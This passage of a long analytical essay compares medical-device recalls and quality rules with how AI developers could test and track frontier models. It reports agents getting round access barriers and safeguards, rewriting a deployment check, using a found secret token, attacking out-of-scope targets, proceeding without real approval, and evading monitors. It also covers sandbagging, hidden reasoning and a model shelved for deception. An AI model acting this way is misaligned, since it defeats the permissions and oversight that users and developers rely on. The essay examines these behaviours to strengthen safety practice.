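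Medtronic revised the formula in March 2021 but introduced another error, dividing by the number of pumps it had shipped, including pumps that no patient was using. If a company ships 100,000 pumps, patients use 50,000 of them and 1,000 of those break, this formula gives a failure rate of 1%, although the rate among pumps in use is 2%. In the same revision, Medtronic raised how often a harm had to occur before it counted as a higher risk. It justified the new thresholds mainly by death rates, and FDA objected that dangerously high or low blood sugar can cause serious harm without killing the patient.

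When the recall began, Medtronic asked customers to inspect the ring and to request a new pump only if they saw damage, although it had been selling pumps with the stronger ring since August. Early in 2020, ACP's *Insulin pumps recalled due to incorrect dosing* (2020) reported 322,005 affected pumps, 26,421 complaints, 2,175 injuries and one death. FDA later gave a far higher number of complaints for the period before the recall. In October 2021, after FDA's inspection, Medtronic offered to replace every pump that had a clear ring. The recall by then covered 463,464 pumps in the United States, according to FDA's *Medtronic Recalls MiniMed Insulin Pumps for Incorrect Insulin Dosing*, which adds that the ring may not have directly caused the reported injuries and deaths.

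Medtronic carried out an effectiveness check that compared the complaint rate for the new pumps with the rate for the old design. It received 322 complaints during the check, found that its criterion had been met, and closed the CAPA on 2 October 2020. FDA blacked out the rates and the length of the check in the public copy of the letter, so outsiders cannot tell whether Medtronic compared pumps of similar age. Age matters because a ring that cracks with wear is less likely to have cracked in a newer pump.

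Complaints about the black ring continued, with 887 between December 2019 and May 2021. In 772 of them, staff cited the original CAPA as the formal investigation instead of looking at the new failures, although that CAPA covered the clear ring. A rule that treated any complaint about the black ring as evidence that the fix had not worked would have sent those complaints back to the CAPA team.

The same warning letter describes a second recall that was too narrow. In June 2018 Medtronic opened a CAPA on a security flaw in the remote controllers for its older pumps, and judged that the flaw could lead to catastrophic harm. It recalled the 15,787 controllers it had shipped in the previous four years but did not notify everyone who had bought one since 1999. Medtronic later told FDA that it would stop using warranty status to decide the scope of recalls involving a risk of harm. AI developers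 similarly have to decide whether a corrective action will cover older models that some customers still run.

### St. Jude: leaving out the unconfirmed cases

An implantable defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and shocks the heart back to normal. In some St. Jude devices, lithium clusters could form inside the battery and short-circuit it, draining it in a day to a few weeks. Surgeons removed one such device in July 2011, and the company recorded evidence of lithium clusters in its analysis that September.

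FDA later reviewed 42 of the company's reports on returned devices from 2011 to 2014. FDA's *Abbott (St Jude Medical Inc.) MARCS-CMS 519686* (2017), another warning letter, says that St. Jude repeatedly recorded that the cause "could not be determined", even when its battery supplier had found evidence of a lithium short. The company called these cases "unconfirmed" and left them out of its risk estimate, which lowered the estimate and delayed the CAPA until December 2013. St. Jude kept distributing devices with the same battery until October 2016.

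St. Jude Medical's recall letter, *Important Medical Device Advisory* (2016), reports that of 398,740 devices sold worldwide, customers had returned 841 whose batteries had run down early and contained lithium clusters.

| Effect on the patient | Confirmed short | Unconfirmed short |
|---|---|---|
| Extra surgery only | 46 | 746 |
| Dizziness | 0 | 37 |
| Fainting | 0 | 10 |
| Death | 0 | 2 |

Counting only confirmed shorts gives a rate of about 1 in 8,700 devices, while counting every case gives about 1 in 470, 18 times as high. Both deaths and all the fainting were among the unconfirmed cases, so anyone who looked only at the confirmed ones would have concluded that the fault had never led to anything worse than surgery to replace the device. Some of the unconfirmed cases may have had other causes, but St. Jude had not identified any other cause.

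The omission also misled the people who were supposed to oversee the process. In presentations in November 2014, staff told management review and the company's medical advisory board that lithium clusters had caused no serious injury or death. St. Jude had finished analysing the device of a patient who died less than three months earlier, and had recorded that cause, too, as undetermined, despite the supplier's evidence.

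FDA may have had the same incomplete information. In late 2014, St. Jude asked the agency to approve a new battery design. The government alleged that the company reported no deaths or serious injuries to FDA at the time, although it knew of one death and two serious injuries (Justice Department, *St. Jude Agrees to Pay $27 Million*). FDA approved the change, and a spokeswoman told MD+DI (2016) that a recall had not seemed necessary because the available data indicated a low risk. St. Jude kept selling devices with the old design, and surgeons implanted thousands of them before the recall.

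The recall also did not stop the supply immediately. In the two weeks or so after it began, patients received seven affected defibrillators that the company's own field representatives still had. St. Jude advised against replacing the device in most patients who already had one, because studies had found complications in 5.5% to 9.1% of such operations. Almost 350,000 of the devices were still in use. An AI developer that hosts its own model can withdraw it from every user within hours, so it can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a maker of implants can.

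The warning letter also describes a fix that bypassed CAPA. After an outside report in August 2016 on the security of St. Jude's devices, the company released new software for its home monitor, first as a pilot in December and then fully on 9 January 2017. It approved the CAPA request only on 7 February, the day FDA's inspection began. Security flaws need fast patches, but the company released this one before anyone had confirmed that it had fully investigated the cause or shown that the patch worked.

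### How an AI developer could make the same mistakes

A developer's AI models often share reward code, training data or an earlier set of weights, much as Philips's machines shared the same foam. For example, Anthropic's reward-code error affected at least three models, and OpenAI's shutdown after the Hugging Face breach at first missed a version. A developer could keep a register of what its models have in common and check it whenever someone opens a corrective action file. The file could then include every model with the shared part until tests clear that model.

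St. Jude's mistake of counting only confirmed cases would be especially easy for AI developers to repeat. They seldom know for certain why a model did something, so such a count would leave out most of what matters. Suppose a monitor flags 50 transcripts in which a model may have evaded a control, and reviewers confirm 5, clear 10 and cannot decide about the other 35. The developer should report between 5 and 40 evasions, and plan for 40 until it learns more.

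The choice of denominator can also hide a problem. Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents amount to about one per 120 million transcripts searched, but most of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking. The rate that matters for safety is incidents per run in which a model had been told to attack a target and could reach the internet, and that rate would be far higher. Medtronic's formula had the same kind of flaw because it included pumps that nobody was using.

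Software teams routinely close new reports as duplicates of a known issue, roughly as Medtronic's staff did with 772 complaints. The label "reward hacking" is broad enough to cover almost any new way a model cheats, so an AI developer could close a report of a new problem as a duplicate. The developer could instead require a duplicate to match the earlier case in both model version and cause, and treat any report that arrives after a fix as evidence about whether the fix worked.

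### Recalls of devices that contain AI

AI-enabled medical devices are the closest thing to a direct test of device rules on AI products. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, published in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025, covered 950 devices that FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, accounted for 182 recall events, according to MedTech Dive. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, followed by delay or loss of function.

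Devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. Tinglong Dai, who led the study, said the "vast majority" of the recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials. This is a correlation, and devices that skip trials may differ in other ways. It is consistent with a review cited by Healthcare Brew (2025), which found that even AI programs with strong data before release frequently do worse in varied clinical settings. The US health department told Healthcare Brew it could not confirm the study's numbers.

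About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Manufacturers may have released devices too early, or they may have caught faults quickly once the devices were in use. The figure somewhat overstates the early risk, because a device authorised in 2024 could not yet have had a late recall. The study includes a survival curve, which adjusts for such differences in follow-up time.

Frontier developers can take only limited guidance from these results, because each of the 950 devices has a stated medical purpose against which its errors can be measured. But if faults in narrow AI products often appear only after release, faults in broader ones probably will too, and a developer would need complaint handling and corrective action ready on the day of release.

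### How often CAPA fails, and the successes that leave no trace

Counts by Medmarc and by Anderson and Tan indicate that FDA inspectors cite corrective action more often than almost any other part of the device rules. Part of the reason is that for years FDA's inspection method included CAPA even in abbreviated visits, while investigators could skip other parts of the QMS. The counts show that CAPA problems are common among the firms FDA cites, but they do not give the share of corrective actions that fail.

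Recalls are also a biased sample because when a manufacturer finds a fault early and removes its cause, there is no recall, no warning letter and usually no public record. Studying only recalls would therefore make CAPA seem to fail more often than it does. Tartal cites a study of 1980s recalls that tried to estimate what better practice could have prevented, but it dealt with design controls, not CAPA.

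Of these three cases, Medtronic's has the best documented success, though it was only partial. Complaints about the clear ring averaged around 1,800 a month between June 2016 and the recall, while complaints about the black ring averaged about 49 a month over the following year and a half. Fewer pumps had the black ring, so the improvement was smaller than those figures suggest, and the public record lacks the data to calculate a rate per pump. However, FDA's recall notice describes pumps with the black ring as the replacement for the faulty ones, which would make little sense if the new ring broke as often. The redesign probably removed much of the problem for new customers, but the company left existing customers with the old part.

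The Philips case is weaker evidence of the same sort. Once the company's formal CAPA covered the right products, it led to the toxicity tests that preceded the recall. If Philips had widened the 2018 file instead of closing it, it could have ordered those tests a year earlier.

Manufacturers can also repair the process itself under regulatory pressure. FDA lifted Medtronic's warning letter in April 2023, 16 months after sending it (Medtronic, 2023). Abbott needed three years, after which FDA concluded that the company appeared to have addressed the violations and said it would check in future inspections whether the improvements had lasted (*Abbott MARCS-CMS 519686*, 2020).

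### The Case for Quality

In 2011 FDA launched the Case for Quality to shift manufacturers' attention from compliance to device quality. It has pursued this with the Medical Device Innovation Consortium, a partnership between government and industry. The participants concluded that CAPA disappoints because many firms put every problem through the same burdensome procedure, which rewards complete paperwork over improvement. Staff who must write the same long file for a misprinted label and an alarm that fails to sound have less time for the alarm, and they have a reason to avoid opening files at all.

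Alternatively, a firm can match its effort to the risk. It sorts problems as they arrive, corrects and briefly documents the minor ones, watches those for trends, and fully investigates only the problems that could cause serious harm. The device rules already permit this, and AI developers would have little choice but to do the same because their agents produce so many anomalies.

Sorting problems by risk depends on an early estimate, however, and Philips, Medtronic and St. Jude each rated a dangerous problem as low risk. Philips even had two tiers, and its 2018 file stayed in the lower one. A lighter procedure for low-risk problems would not have helped any of the patients in these three recalls.

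A developer could guard against this by having someone outside the product team regrade a random sample of the minor cases. Suppose it files 500 minor cases in a year and has misjudged 5 of them. A reviewer who rereads 60 has a 47% chance of seeing at least one of the five, and one who rereads 150 has an 83% chance. Rereading 150 short records is much less work than writing 500 long ones. The reviewer would need the original evidence, since someone reading only the written summaries at St. Jude would have found nothing wrong.

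### Whether AI developers would import only the paperwork

A discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, was about whether AI companies could learn from high-reliability organisations, such as the operators of nuclear plants and aircraft carriers, which do dangerous work with very few accidents. One objection, which applies equally to CAPA, was that AI developers might copy the forms and meetings without the habits that make them useful, and would then feel safer even though their safety had not improved.

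The recalls support the view that complete paperwork is weak evidence of a real investigation. FDA acknowledged that Medtronic had followed its written procedure, but told the company that "we disagree with your characterization of the risk threshold". Philips's managers discussed the foam at each of their reviews, and St. Jude presented its battery problem to two boards. When Medtronic re-examined its other corrective and preventive action (CAPA) files after the inspection, it found 38 that needed correction or clarification and 14 that needed a new plan for monitoring complaints. AI developers face a further temptation, because a model can write a complete and plausible investigation file in minutes. If they used one this way, a complete file would be even weaker evidence that anyone had investigated.

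The paperwork did make these failures possible to trace. The FDA could establish that Philips knew of the foam problem in 2015, and that St. Jude left a death out of its presentations, because the companies had to keep dated complaints, test reports and risk assessments. By contrast, OpenAI's technical report does not explain the decision of 27 June. A required record of who decided, on what evidence and against which rule would let an outsider judge that decision.

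A developer could also adopt the parts of device quality management that are hardest to perform for show, such as counting undecided cases as failures or automatically reopening an old file when a new report arrives. Staff must follow these rules whatever they believe about the risk, and an outsider can check compliance by comparing the raw reports with the files. Such rules would have affected all three recalls more than extra paperwork.

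This reply depends on someone outside the company reading the records in time. FDA's account of Philips's 2018 file comes from an inspection that began two months after the recall, although the agency had sent the company warning letters before. Although the records explained the delay, they did not shorten it for the people using the machines.

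## Design controls applied to training a model

Philips switched to new foam, Medtronic to a stronger ring, and St. Jude to a different battery. These corrective actions could begin only after the old designs had failed in use. Design controls are meant to find such faults before release.

### Why US law covers design

The 1978 device rule dealt with manufacturing, so a factory could comply with it while building a bad design. In the preamble to *Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP) Final Rule; Quality System Regulation* (1996), FDA attributed about 44% of the quality problems behind voluntary recalls to design errors that adequate controls might have prevented. The devices ranged from patient chair lifts to pacemakers. This matches Tartal's figure, except that FDA's is a share of the quality problems rather than of the recalls.

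A later study of recalls found a far higher share for software. Design errors caused over 90% of software-related device failures, generally because nobody had validated the software before routine production. Copying software or model weights rarely introduces faults, so nearly every fault in a copy must already be in the original.

Some commenters objected that design controls would stifle creativity. FDA answered that the controls do not apply to research or feasibility studies. The controls start once a firm decides to develop a design, and FDA asked firms to document where research ends. An AI developer that copied this rule would exempt some of its most dangerous work, since the model behind most of the Hugging Face breach was a research prototype.

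FDA's treatment of clinical trials is a better precedent. The agency exempts trial devices from most manufacturing rules but not from design controls, because a manufacturer that started design controls after the trials would be too late to benefit from them. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could start design controls when a model first gets tools that might reach real systems, whether or not it plans to release the model.

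### The stages, using a pump alarm

Clause 7.3 of ISO 13485 begins with planning. A team designing an infusion pump's alarm writes down the stages of the work, who is responsible for each stage, and when reviews will take place. The team updates the plan as the design changes.

Design inputs are the requirements, stated in measurable terms. Nurses need to know promptly when the pump stops, so the team specifies that the alarm must sound within five seconds and reach 65 decibels at three metres. Design outputs are what the team produces to meet the inputs, such as the speaker, circuit, software, labels and manufacturing instructions.

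In verification, an engineer stops the pump on a bench, times the alarm and measures its volume. In validation, nurses use the pump on a real or simulated ward. An alarm that met the timing and volume requirements could still fail validation if it sounded like the alarm on another machine. FDA wants the final validation done on production units or their equivalents, because skilled staff usually build prototypes in better conditions than a factory's. Design transfer then ensures that the factory can build the design correctly every time.

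Design reviews take place at major decision points along the way. Each must include someone with no direct responsibility for the stage under review.

### Hazards, controls and residual risk

Firms apply ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, alongside these stages. *MQG4AI* (Elia, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as a cycle in which the firm analyses, evaluates and controls risks, repeating these steps until the remaining risk meets the criteria in its plan. Risk here means the probability of a harm combined with its severity.

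For the pump, the hazard is a stoppage that nobody notices, and the harm is injury to the patient. Suppose a pump stops once in 1,000 days of use, that without an alarm nurses miss one stoppage in five, and that one missed stoppage in 20 injures the patient. The risk is then one injury in 100,000 days. The alarm is a control, and if it alerts a nurse to 99 of every 100 stoppages they would have missed, the residual risk, or the risk that remains, is one injury in 10 million days. If the residual risk is still too high and the firm cannot practicably reduce it, the firm may weigh it against the device's benefits.

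A control can create a new hazard. Nurses may mute an alarm that goes off too often, so the team also has to analyse false alarms. An AI agent that keeps asking for permission creates a similar problem, because users may start approving requests without reading them.

The arithmetic is less reliable for agents. Suppose that after training, a model still tries to get round a restriction in one of every 1,000 tasks, and that a monitor missed one in ten such attempts in testing. Multiplying the two rates gives one undetected attempt in 10,000 tasks, but only if the monitor catches the model's remaining attempts as often as it caught the test attempts. Fitting an alarm to a pump does not make the pump's faults harder to detect, but a model that still makes attempts after training may also be better at hiding them.

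### Which stages AI developers already perform

Developers have two kinds of document that could serve as design inputs. Behaviour specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, describe how a model should act. Safety frameworks are published policies that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework puts a model at its Critical level for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them. A model also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the first model the company placed at this level, which requires stronger safeguards both during development and before release.

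| Stage | Counterpart in model development | Practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning (clause 7.3.2) | A plan for each training run, with reviews and named people who can stop it | Partial: OpenAI set new safety requirements before restarting a large run in August |
| Inputs (7.3.3) | Behaviour specifications and safety framework thresholds | Partial: mostly in words, with few numerical limits on behaviour |
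| Outputs (7.3.4) | Weights, system prompts (standing instructions) and classifiers | Yes |
| Review (7.3.5) | Decisions to continue training, allow internal use or release | Yes, though the pass marks are rarely public |
| Verification (7.3.6) | Alignment tests against the specification | Yes, usually scored against the previous model |
| Validation (7.3.7) | Tests in realistic use | Partial: simulated and internal work, but not each customer's use |
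| Transfer (7.3.8) | A check that the system customers get matches the one tested | No clear public counterpart |
| Risk management (ISO 14971) | Estimates of harm with and without safeguards | Partial: developed for catastrophic risks, much less for everyday overreach |

Design inputs can also conflict. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses legal requirements, overlaps with its Preparedness Framework, and the two may define catastrophic risk differently. The device rule requires manufacturers to have a procedure for resolving incomplete, ambiguous or conflicting requirements.

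### One requirement from input to release

Consider the requirement that an agent must stop when it cannot do a task within its permissions. As a testable design input, it might read:

- If every way of finishing a task needs access or approval that the agent lacks, it must stop or ask someone with authority, and report what blocked it.
- It must try to get round the block in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such tasks, at 95% confidence, at its highest reasoning setting and with outside safeguards switched off.
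- It must not stop in more than 2% of the tasks it could finish within its permissions.

Without the last line, a model that always stopped would pass. By the 3/n rule, showing that a model meets the limit of 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000 independent tasks with no attempt. The limit should come from the risk analysis. If a customer's agents ran into 10,000 such blocks a year, the limit would allow up to ten attempts a year, and the developer would have to show that its other safeguards could handle them.

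At the planning stage, before training, the developer decides who owns the requirement and sets the limits the model must meet. The developer can build the tests later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, says that OpenAI built two of its tests of whether the model obeys restrictions only after training had finished. This prevents the model from training on the tests. But a developer that also waits until then to choose the pass mark can choose one that the model already meets.

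Three design outputs help to meet the requirement: the trained weights, a system prompt that tells the agent when to ask for confirmation, and a monitor that can halt the agent. OpenAI's tests in simulated workplaces show the effects of the first two separately. With no written policy on when to ask, the older GPT-5.6 Sol caused a misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of tasks, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in 3.4%. Giving the models the policy reduced these figures to 8.0% and 3.0%. The policy helped the older model much more, but the newer model did better without it than the older one did with it. Each output should be traceable to the input it serves, and device manufacturers record these links in a traceability matrix.

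Three tests in the system card come close to verifying the requirement. In the first, a second model blocked the agent's command as unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past the block in 5% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In the second, the agent met a barrier in its environment, such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past the barrier in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. The third used the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with a second copy of the answer planted in infrastructure that the agent was not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that infrastructure in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra made no such attack, although it solved only 1.3% of the tasks legitimately.

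A rate of 19% is a large improvement on 64% but still 190 times the proposed limit. OpenAI points out that the barriers were mostly low-stakes and that outside safeguards would plausibly have stopped many attempts. A developer could reasonably set a looser limit for minor barriers, but 19% would exceed even a 10% limit.

This requirement is harder to validate, and the workplace tests cannot do it because every task in them has a safe way to finish. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had GPT-6 Astra take the final turn. A monitor flagged 34 of the results as behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

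The limit applies only to tasks in which the agent was blocked, so the overall rate of 34 flags in 54,218 tasks (0.063%) doesn't show that the requirement was met, even though it is below the limit. If the agent was blocked in one task in 100, and all 34 flags came from those tasks, the rate would be about 6%. To check the requirement, OpenAI would need to count the blocked tasks.

A LessWrong post, *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, objects to drawing broad conclusions about alignment from counts of flags on mundane tasks. That objection is weaker against a narrow requirement like this one, because people delegate mundane tasks to agents every day and expect them to respect permissions. It still applies to rare and severe failures. The UK AI Security Institute looked for those by simulating difficult hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by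 accident. GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they explicitly ruled it out. Two cases are too few to estimate the second rate precisely, but a model with this result would fail a test requiring 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

Design transfer, the step that moves a design into production, is partly easier for a model than for a pump because every copy of the weights is identical. The system around the weights can still differ, both between testing and deployment and from one product to another. OpenAI tested restrictions without the safeguards outside the model, and Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version. When OpenAI's monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but when a customer's own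 software is using the model through the API, the task is stopped. Under the device rule, a manufacturer that validates an equivalent of the production unit must document the differences and justify why the results still apply. AI developers could easily do the same in a system card.

### Where the specification runs out

Some of the flagged Codex cases that OpenAI describes show how hard it is to define a permission. In one, a user asked the model to deploy urgent changes directly from an unreviewed branch (a separate copy of the code). A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch, so the model rewrote the deployment script to make an exception. Whether the user's request gave the model permission to change the safeguard depends on whether the user had authority over it, which the model may have had no way to know.

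In another case, a user asked the model to investigate duplicate notifications. It found a secret token in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service. The model was able to read the settings, but nobody had said it could use the token. A design input that defines permissions by what the system allows would allow this behaviour, while one that requires explicit approval for every credential might make the agent useless for debugging.

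A requirement to "ask someone with authority" would have to specify that silence and automated replies do not count as approval. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%), including cases where it had recognised them as automated. The requirement would also have to say what stopping means halfway through a job, since an agent that halts after moving half of a company's records may do more damage than one that finishes.

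The device rule allows for gaps like these. Commenters on the drafts of the 1996 rule pointed out that inputs could never "completely" address a device's intended use, and FDA left the word out of the final version. Manufacturers do not have to foresee every event, but they must refine their inputs as test results come in. An AI developer could send each disputed case to a named person whose ruling then becomes part of the specification. It could also have several people grade the same cases separately. If they often disagree, the requirement is not yet clear enough to train or test a model on.

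### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without asking for directions. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported its actions. Both behaviours are part of the requirement to stop and report.

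In medical device terms, this was a design review that stopped a release. It is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can affect its decisions, since the company gave up a nearly finished product the day before its annual developer conference.

The criteria OpenAI had fixed beforehand are less clear. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a blocking alignment evaluation, in place by early September, that a model must pass before staff can use it internally. But the public explanation for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra compares it with the previous model, whose system card also reports alignment results mainly as comparisons, without pass marks. "The bar" may have been a numerical limit, a rule that no model may be worse than the last, or a judgement that managers made after seeing the results.

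Requiring a new model to be no worse than the previous one is a legitimate criterion and easy to apply, but it permits any faults the previous model had. On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. A new model that carried out such attacks at the same rate as GPT-6 Astra would still meet this criterion.

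The requirements may also have conflicted. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that people expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human assistance. Training a model to finish more work alone can easily make it less willing to stop and ask. A design input that set limits on both autonomy and willingness to ask would have exposed the conflict early, and a review partway through training could have caught the decline in willingness to ask before OpenAI had a launch date.

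Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, supports OpenAI's decision to scrap the model but objects that the company seems to have made it alone. A company has a financial incentive to release its best model, and users responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. If GPT-6.1 Astra went through this procedure, the people who made the final decision were also responsible for the company's revenue. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

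Design controls would not fully answer Jackson. The independent person in a design review can be an employee, as long as they are not responsible for the stage under review. FDA investigators check a firm's design process without judging whether the design is safe. For high-risk devices, the FDA judges safety in a separate approval process before sale.

OpenAI plans to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. A device manufacturer that sent a design back in this way would record which requirement the design had failed, what the team changed and whether the new version passed the same test. A similar record at OpenAI would also show whether GPT-6.1 Astra had passed the earlier evaluation for internal use. If it had, that evaluation missed a problem that the later tests found.

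### Whether a general-purpose model can have design inputs

A frontier model has no single intended use, and some of its capabilities become apparent only after training. A critic could therefore say that developers would have to write the requirements after the product exists.

A model's lack of a single intended use is the lesser problem. FDA accepts that a device may have several intended uses and need a separate validation for each. FDA also explains in its guidance to manufacturers that design controls prescribe no particular practices because they have to suit so many kinds of device. Some requirements do not depend on the use. For example, an agent should respect its permissions whether it is booking travel or repairing code.

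Unpredictable capabilities are harder to handle, but a developer can write conditional requirements for them before training. Safety frameworks do this by specifying which safeguards a model must have if it turns out to have a given capability. This let OpenAI have a requirement ready when Astra reached the Critical level, without having to predict that it would.

Conditional requirements cover only capabilities that somebody has thought of. OpenAI started developing tests for unprompted contact between agents only after it had happened in the Hugging Face incident. The requirements also depend on accurate test results. According to Transformer, OpenAI wrote that it probably could not catch the model if the model covertly sandbagged, or deliberately did badly on a test. A model that hid a capability this way could stay below the threshold that triggers the safeguards.

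One reply is to control the development process as well as the product. In 1996, FDA said that verification and even validation could not give enough assurance for some devices, especially those with extensive software, so it required design controls for all automated devices. Elia and colleagues propose "quality gates" throughout the life cycle of a high-risk AI system, where the team documents its design decisions and the risks they address. OpenAI applied a gate of this kind when it held back a large reinforcement learning run until 28 August 2026, after it had set new safety and security requirements for the training environment.

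Process controls work best when engineers know how the process affects the product. They know what temperature and time will sterilise an instrument, for example, but nobody has comparable knowledge of training. GPT-6 Astra became much better at controlling its own chain of thought, which makes that chain of thought less trustworthy as evidence, and this ability increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is fairly confident that significant direct pressure on the chain of thought did not cause this, and is still looking for the cause. A developer can therefore follow a sound process and still get a model with a property it did not want. Process controls prevent known errors, such as letting graders read the chain of thought, but they cannot replace tests of the finished model.

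### Controls for each deployment

Another reply is to apply design controls to each deployment, since a deployment can have a stated intended use. Device regulators already do roughly this with generative AI, by regulating the product that has a medical purpose and holding its manufacturer responsible for the model inside it. FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee devoted its first meeting, in November 2024, to devices that use generative AI.

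The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published a draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* on 7 April 2026. It covers AI in medical devices from planning and design through data collection, model building, verification and validation, deployment and monitoring to withdrawal from use. The draft keeps the existing QMS and ISO 14971 framework and adds risks particular to AI, including users who rely too heavily on the output and models that perform worse when real patients differ from the training data.

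The draft is neither regulation nor guidance. It says generative AI "may warrant additional considerations" but does not try to cover them in full. It lists one risk that directly concerns frontier developers, which is that a device may get worse because a third party has changed the general-purpose model inside it. The device maker is expected to manage that risk even though it neither trained the model nor controls updates after release. A hospital supplier could validate an assistant for summarising patient notes in March and, because the model had changed, be selling a different one in April. Philips had a similar weakness when it lacked a written quality agreement with its foam supplier, but the model's supplier would be much larger than most of its customers.

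Controls for each deployment would also miss failures that happen before any customer has the model, unless developers count their own uses as deployments, which they could easily do. "A coding agent for OpenAI's engineers" is a stated use with known users, tools and permissions, and OpenAI has already tested GPT-6 Astra on tens of thousands of tasks from that use. "A hacking test inside a sealed network" is another. The Hugging Face breach began in a use at least as easy to describe as a pump's. Each use could have its own inputs, validation and review.

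This approach works least well for open access through an API, because the developer often does not know what a customer is building. The developer can set requirements that hold for every use, publish the conditions under which it tested them, and leave customers to validate the model for their particular purpose. Many customers have no quality system, so that validation may never happen.

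## Design history files and traceable records

Device makers have to document each stage of design control and what the factory builds. When a device fails, investigators use these records to work out whether the fault lies in one unit, in the instructions for making it or in the design.

### Three device records

A manufacturer keeps a design history file for each type or family of device as evidence of how the team arrived at the design. For the infusion pump, the file would include the reason for the alarm's five-second limit, the test results and the minutes of the design reviews.

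The device master record specifies the product. FDA's *Device master record* (2011), the text of the older rule, lists drawings, software specifications, production methods, acceptance criteria, labelling and servicing procedures. The device history record gives the dates of manufacture for each unit or batch, the quantities made and released, the control numbers and the results that show the devices met the specification. FDA dropped these names in the new rule but says ISO 13485 requires largely the same contents in a medical device file and a batch record.

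Suppose a pump's alarm fails to sound. If the unit's history record lists version 2.0 of the alarm software and the master record specifies 2.1, the factory made a mistake and the design may be sound. If the two match, investigators check the design file to see whether anyone tested the alarm in the conditions in which it failed.

An AI developer could separate its records in the same way. Its design file would give the reasons for the training method and safeguards. Its master record would specify how to train the model, including the data, the reward code and the standing instructions. Its history record would show what happened in one training run, including any departures from the master record.

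Each deployment of a model needs its own history, unlike each copy of the weights, because prompts and tools vary between deployments. Device engineers have tracked versions and configuration changes for decades, but Bouthillier writes in *AI needs a quality management system* that many organisations using AI cannot tell which model version produced a result, which prompt was active or when the configuration last changed.

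### The traceability matrix

A traceability matrix is a table that links each hazard to the requirement meant to control it, the design output that meets the requirement, the test of that output, and the test result. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that FDA's draft guidance asks manufacturers to include a matrix tracing design inputs to outputs.

An investigator follows the matrix backwards. For the silent pump, they would look for the hazard of a stoppage that nobody notices, and what they find tells them where to look next:

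- No row: nobody foresaw the hazard, so the risk analysis was incomplete.
- A row with no test: nobody verified the alarm.
- A failed test: someone released the pump anyway, and the file should name them and give their reasons.
- A passed test: the test did not represent real use, or this pump differs from the one that engineers tested.

The matrix below does the same for a frontier model. The requirements are illustrative, and the results come from the tests and incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic described in earlier sections.

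| Hazard | Requirement | Design output | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent gets round a restriction | It tries in fewer than 1 in 1,000 blocked tasks | Trained weights, permission instructions, monitor | Simulated tasks with barriers | Failed: GPT-6 Astra tried in 19% of runs |
| Agents in separate runs work together | No run can read what another run writes | Sandbox and shared package service | Plant a message in one run and look for it in another | No known test: agents were exchanging messages by May 2026 |
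| Training teaches a model to hide its reasoning | Reward code never receives the chain of thought | Reward code | Change only the reasoning text and compare scores | Failed: 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes exposed it |
| Impossible tasks encourage cheating | Every task has a legitimate solution or rewards the agent for stopping | Task set and grader | Run a known solution to each task | Open: no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks |

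An investigator who started from OpenAI's message board would trace the problem to the package service and then to the missing test, without needing to explain the model's behaviour. Asking why the agents sought help would lead the investigator to the impossible tasks.

The matrix narrows the search less when the output is the trained weights. A pump's speaker serves only the alarm requirements, so an investigator can ignore it when the motor fails. A model's weights serve almost every requirement for its behaviour, and further training may change any of those weights. Developers therefore have to record which version of the weights produced each result. The matrix works about as well for sandboxes, reward code and task sets as it does for a pump, because they are ordinary software.

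### What a record of one training run would hold

The history record for a training run would need eight kinds of entry. Checkpoints are copies of the weights that a developer saves during training.

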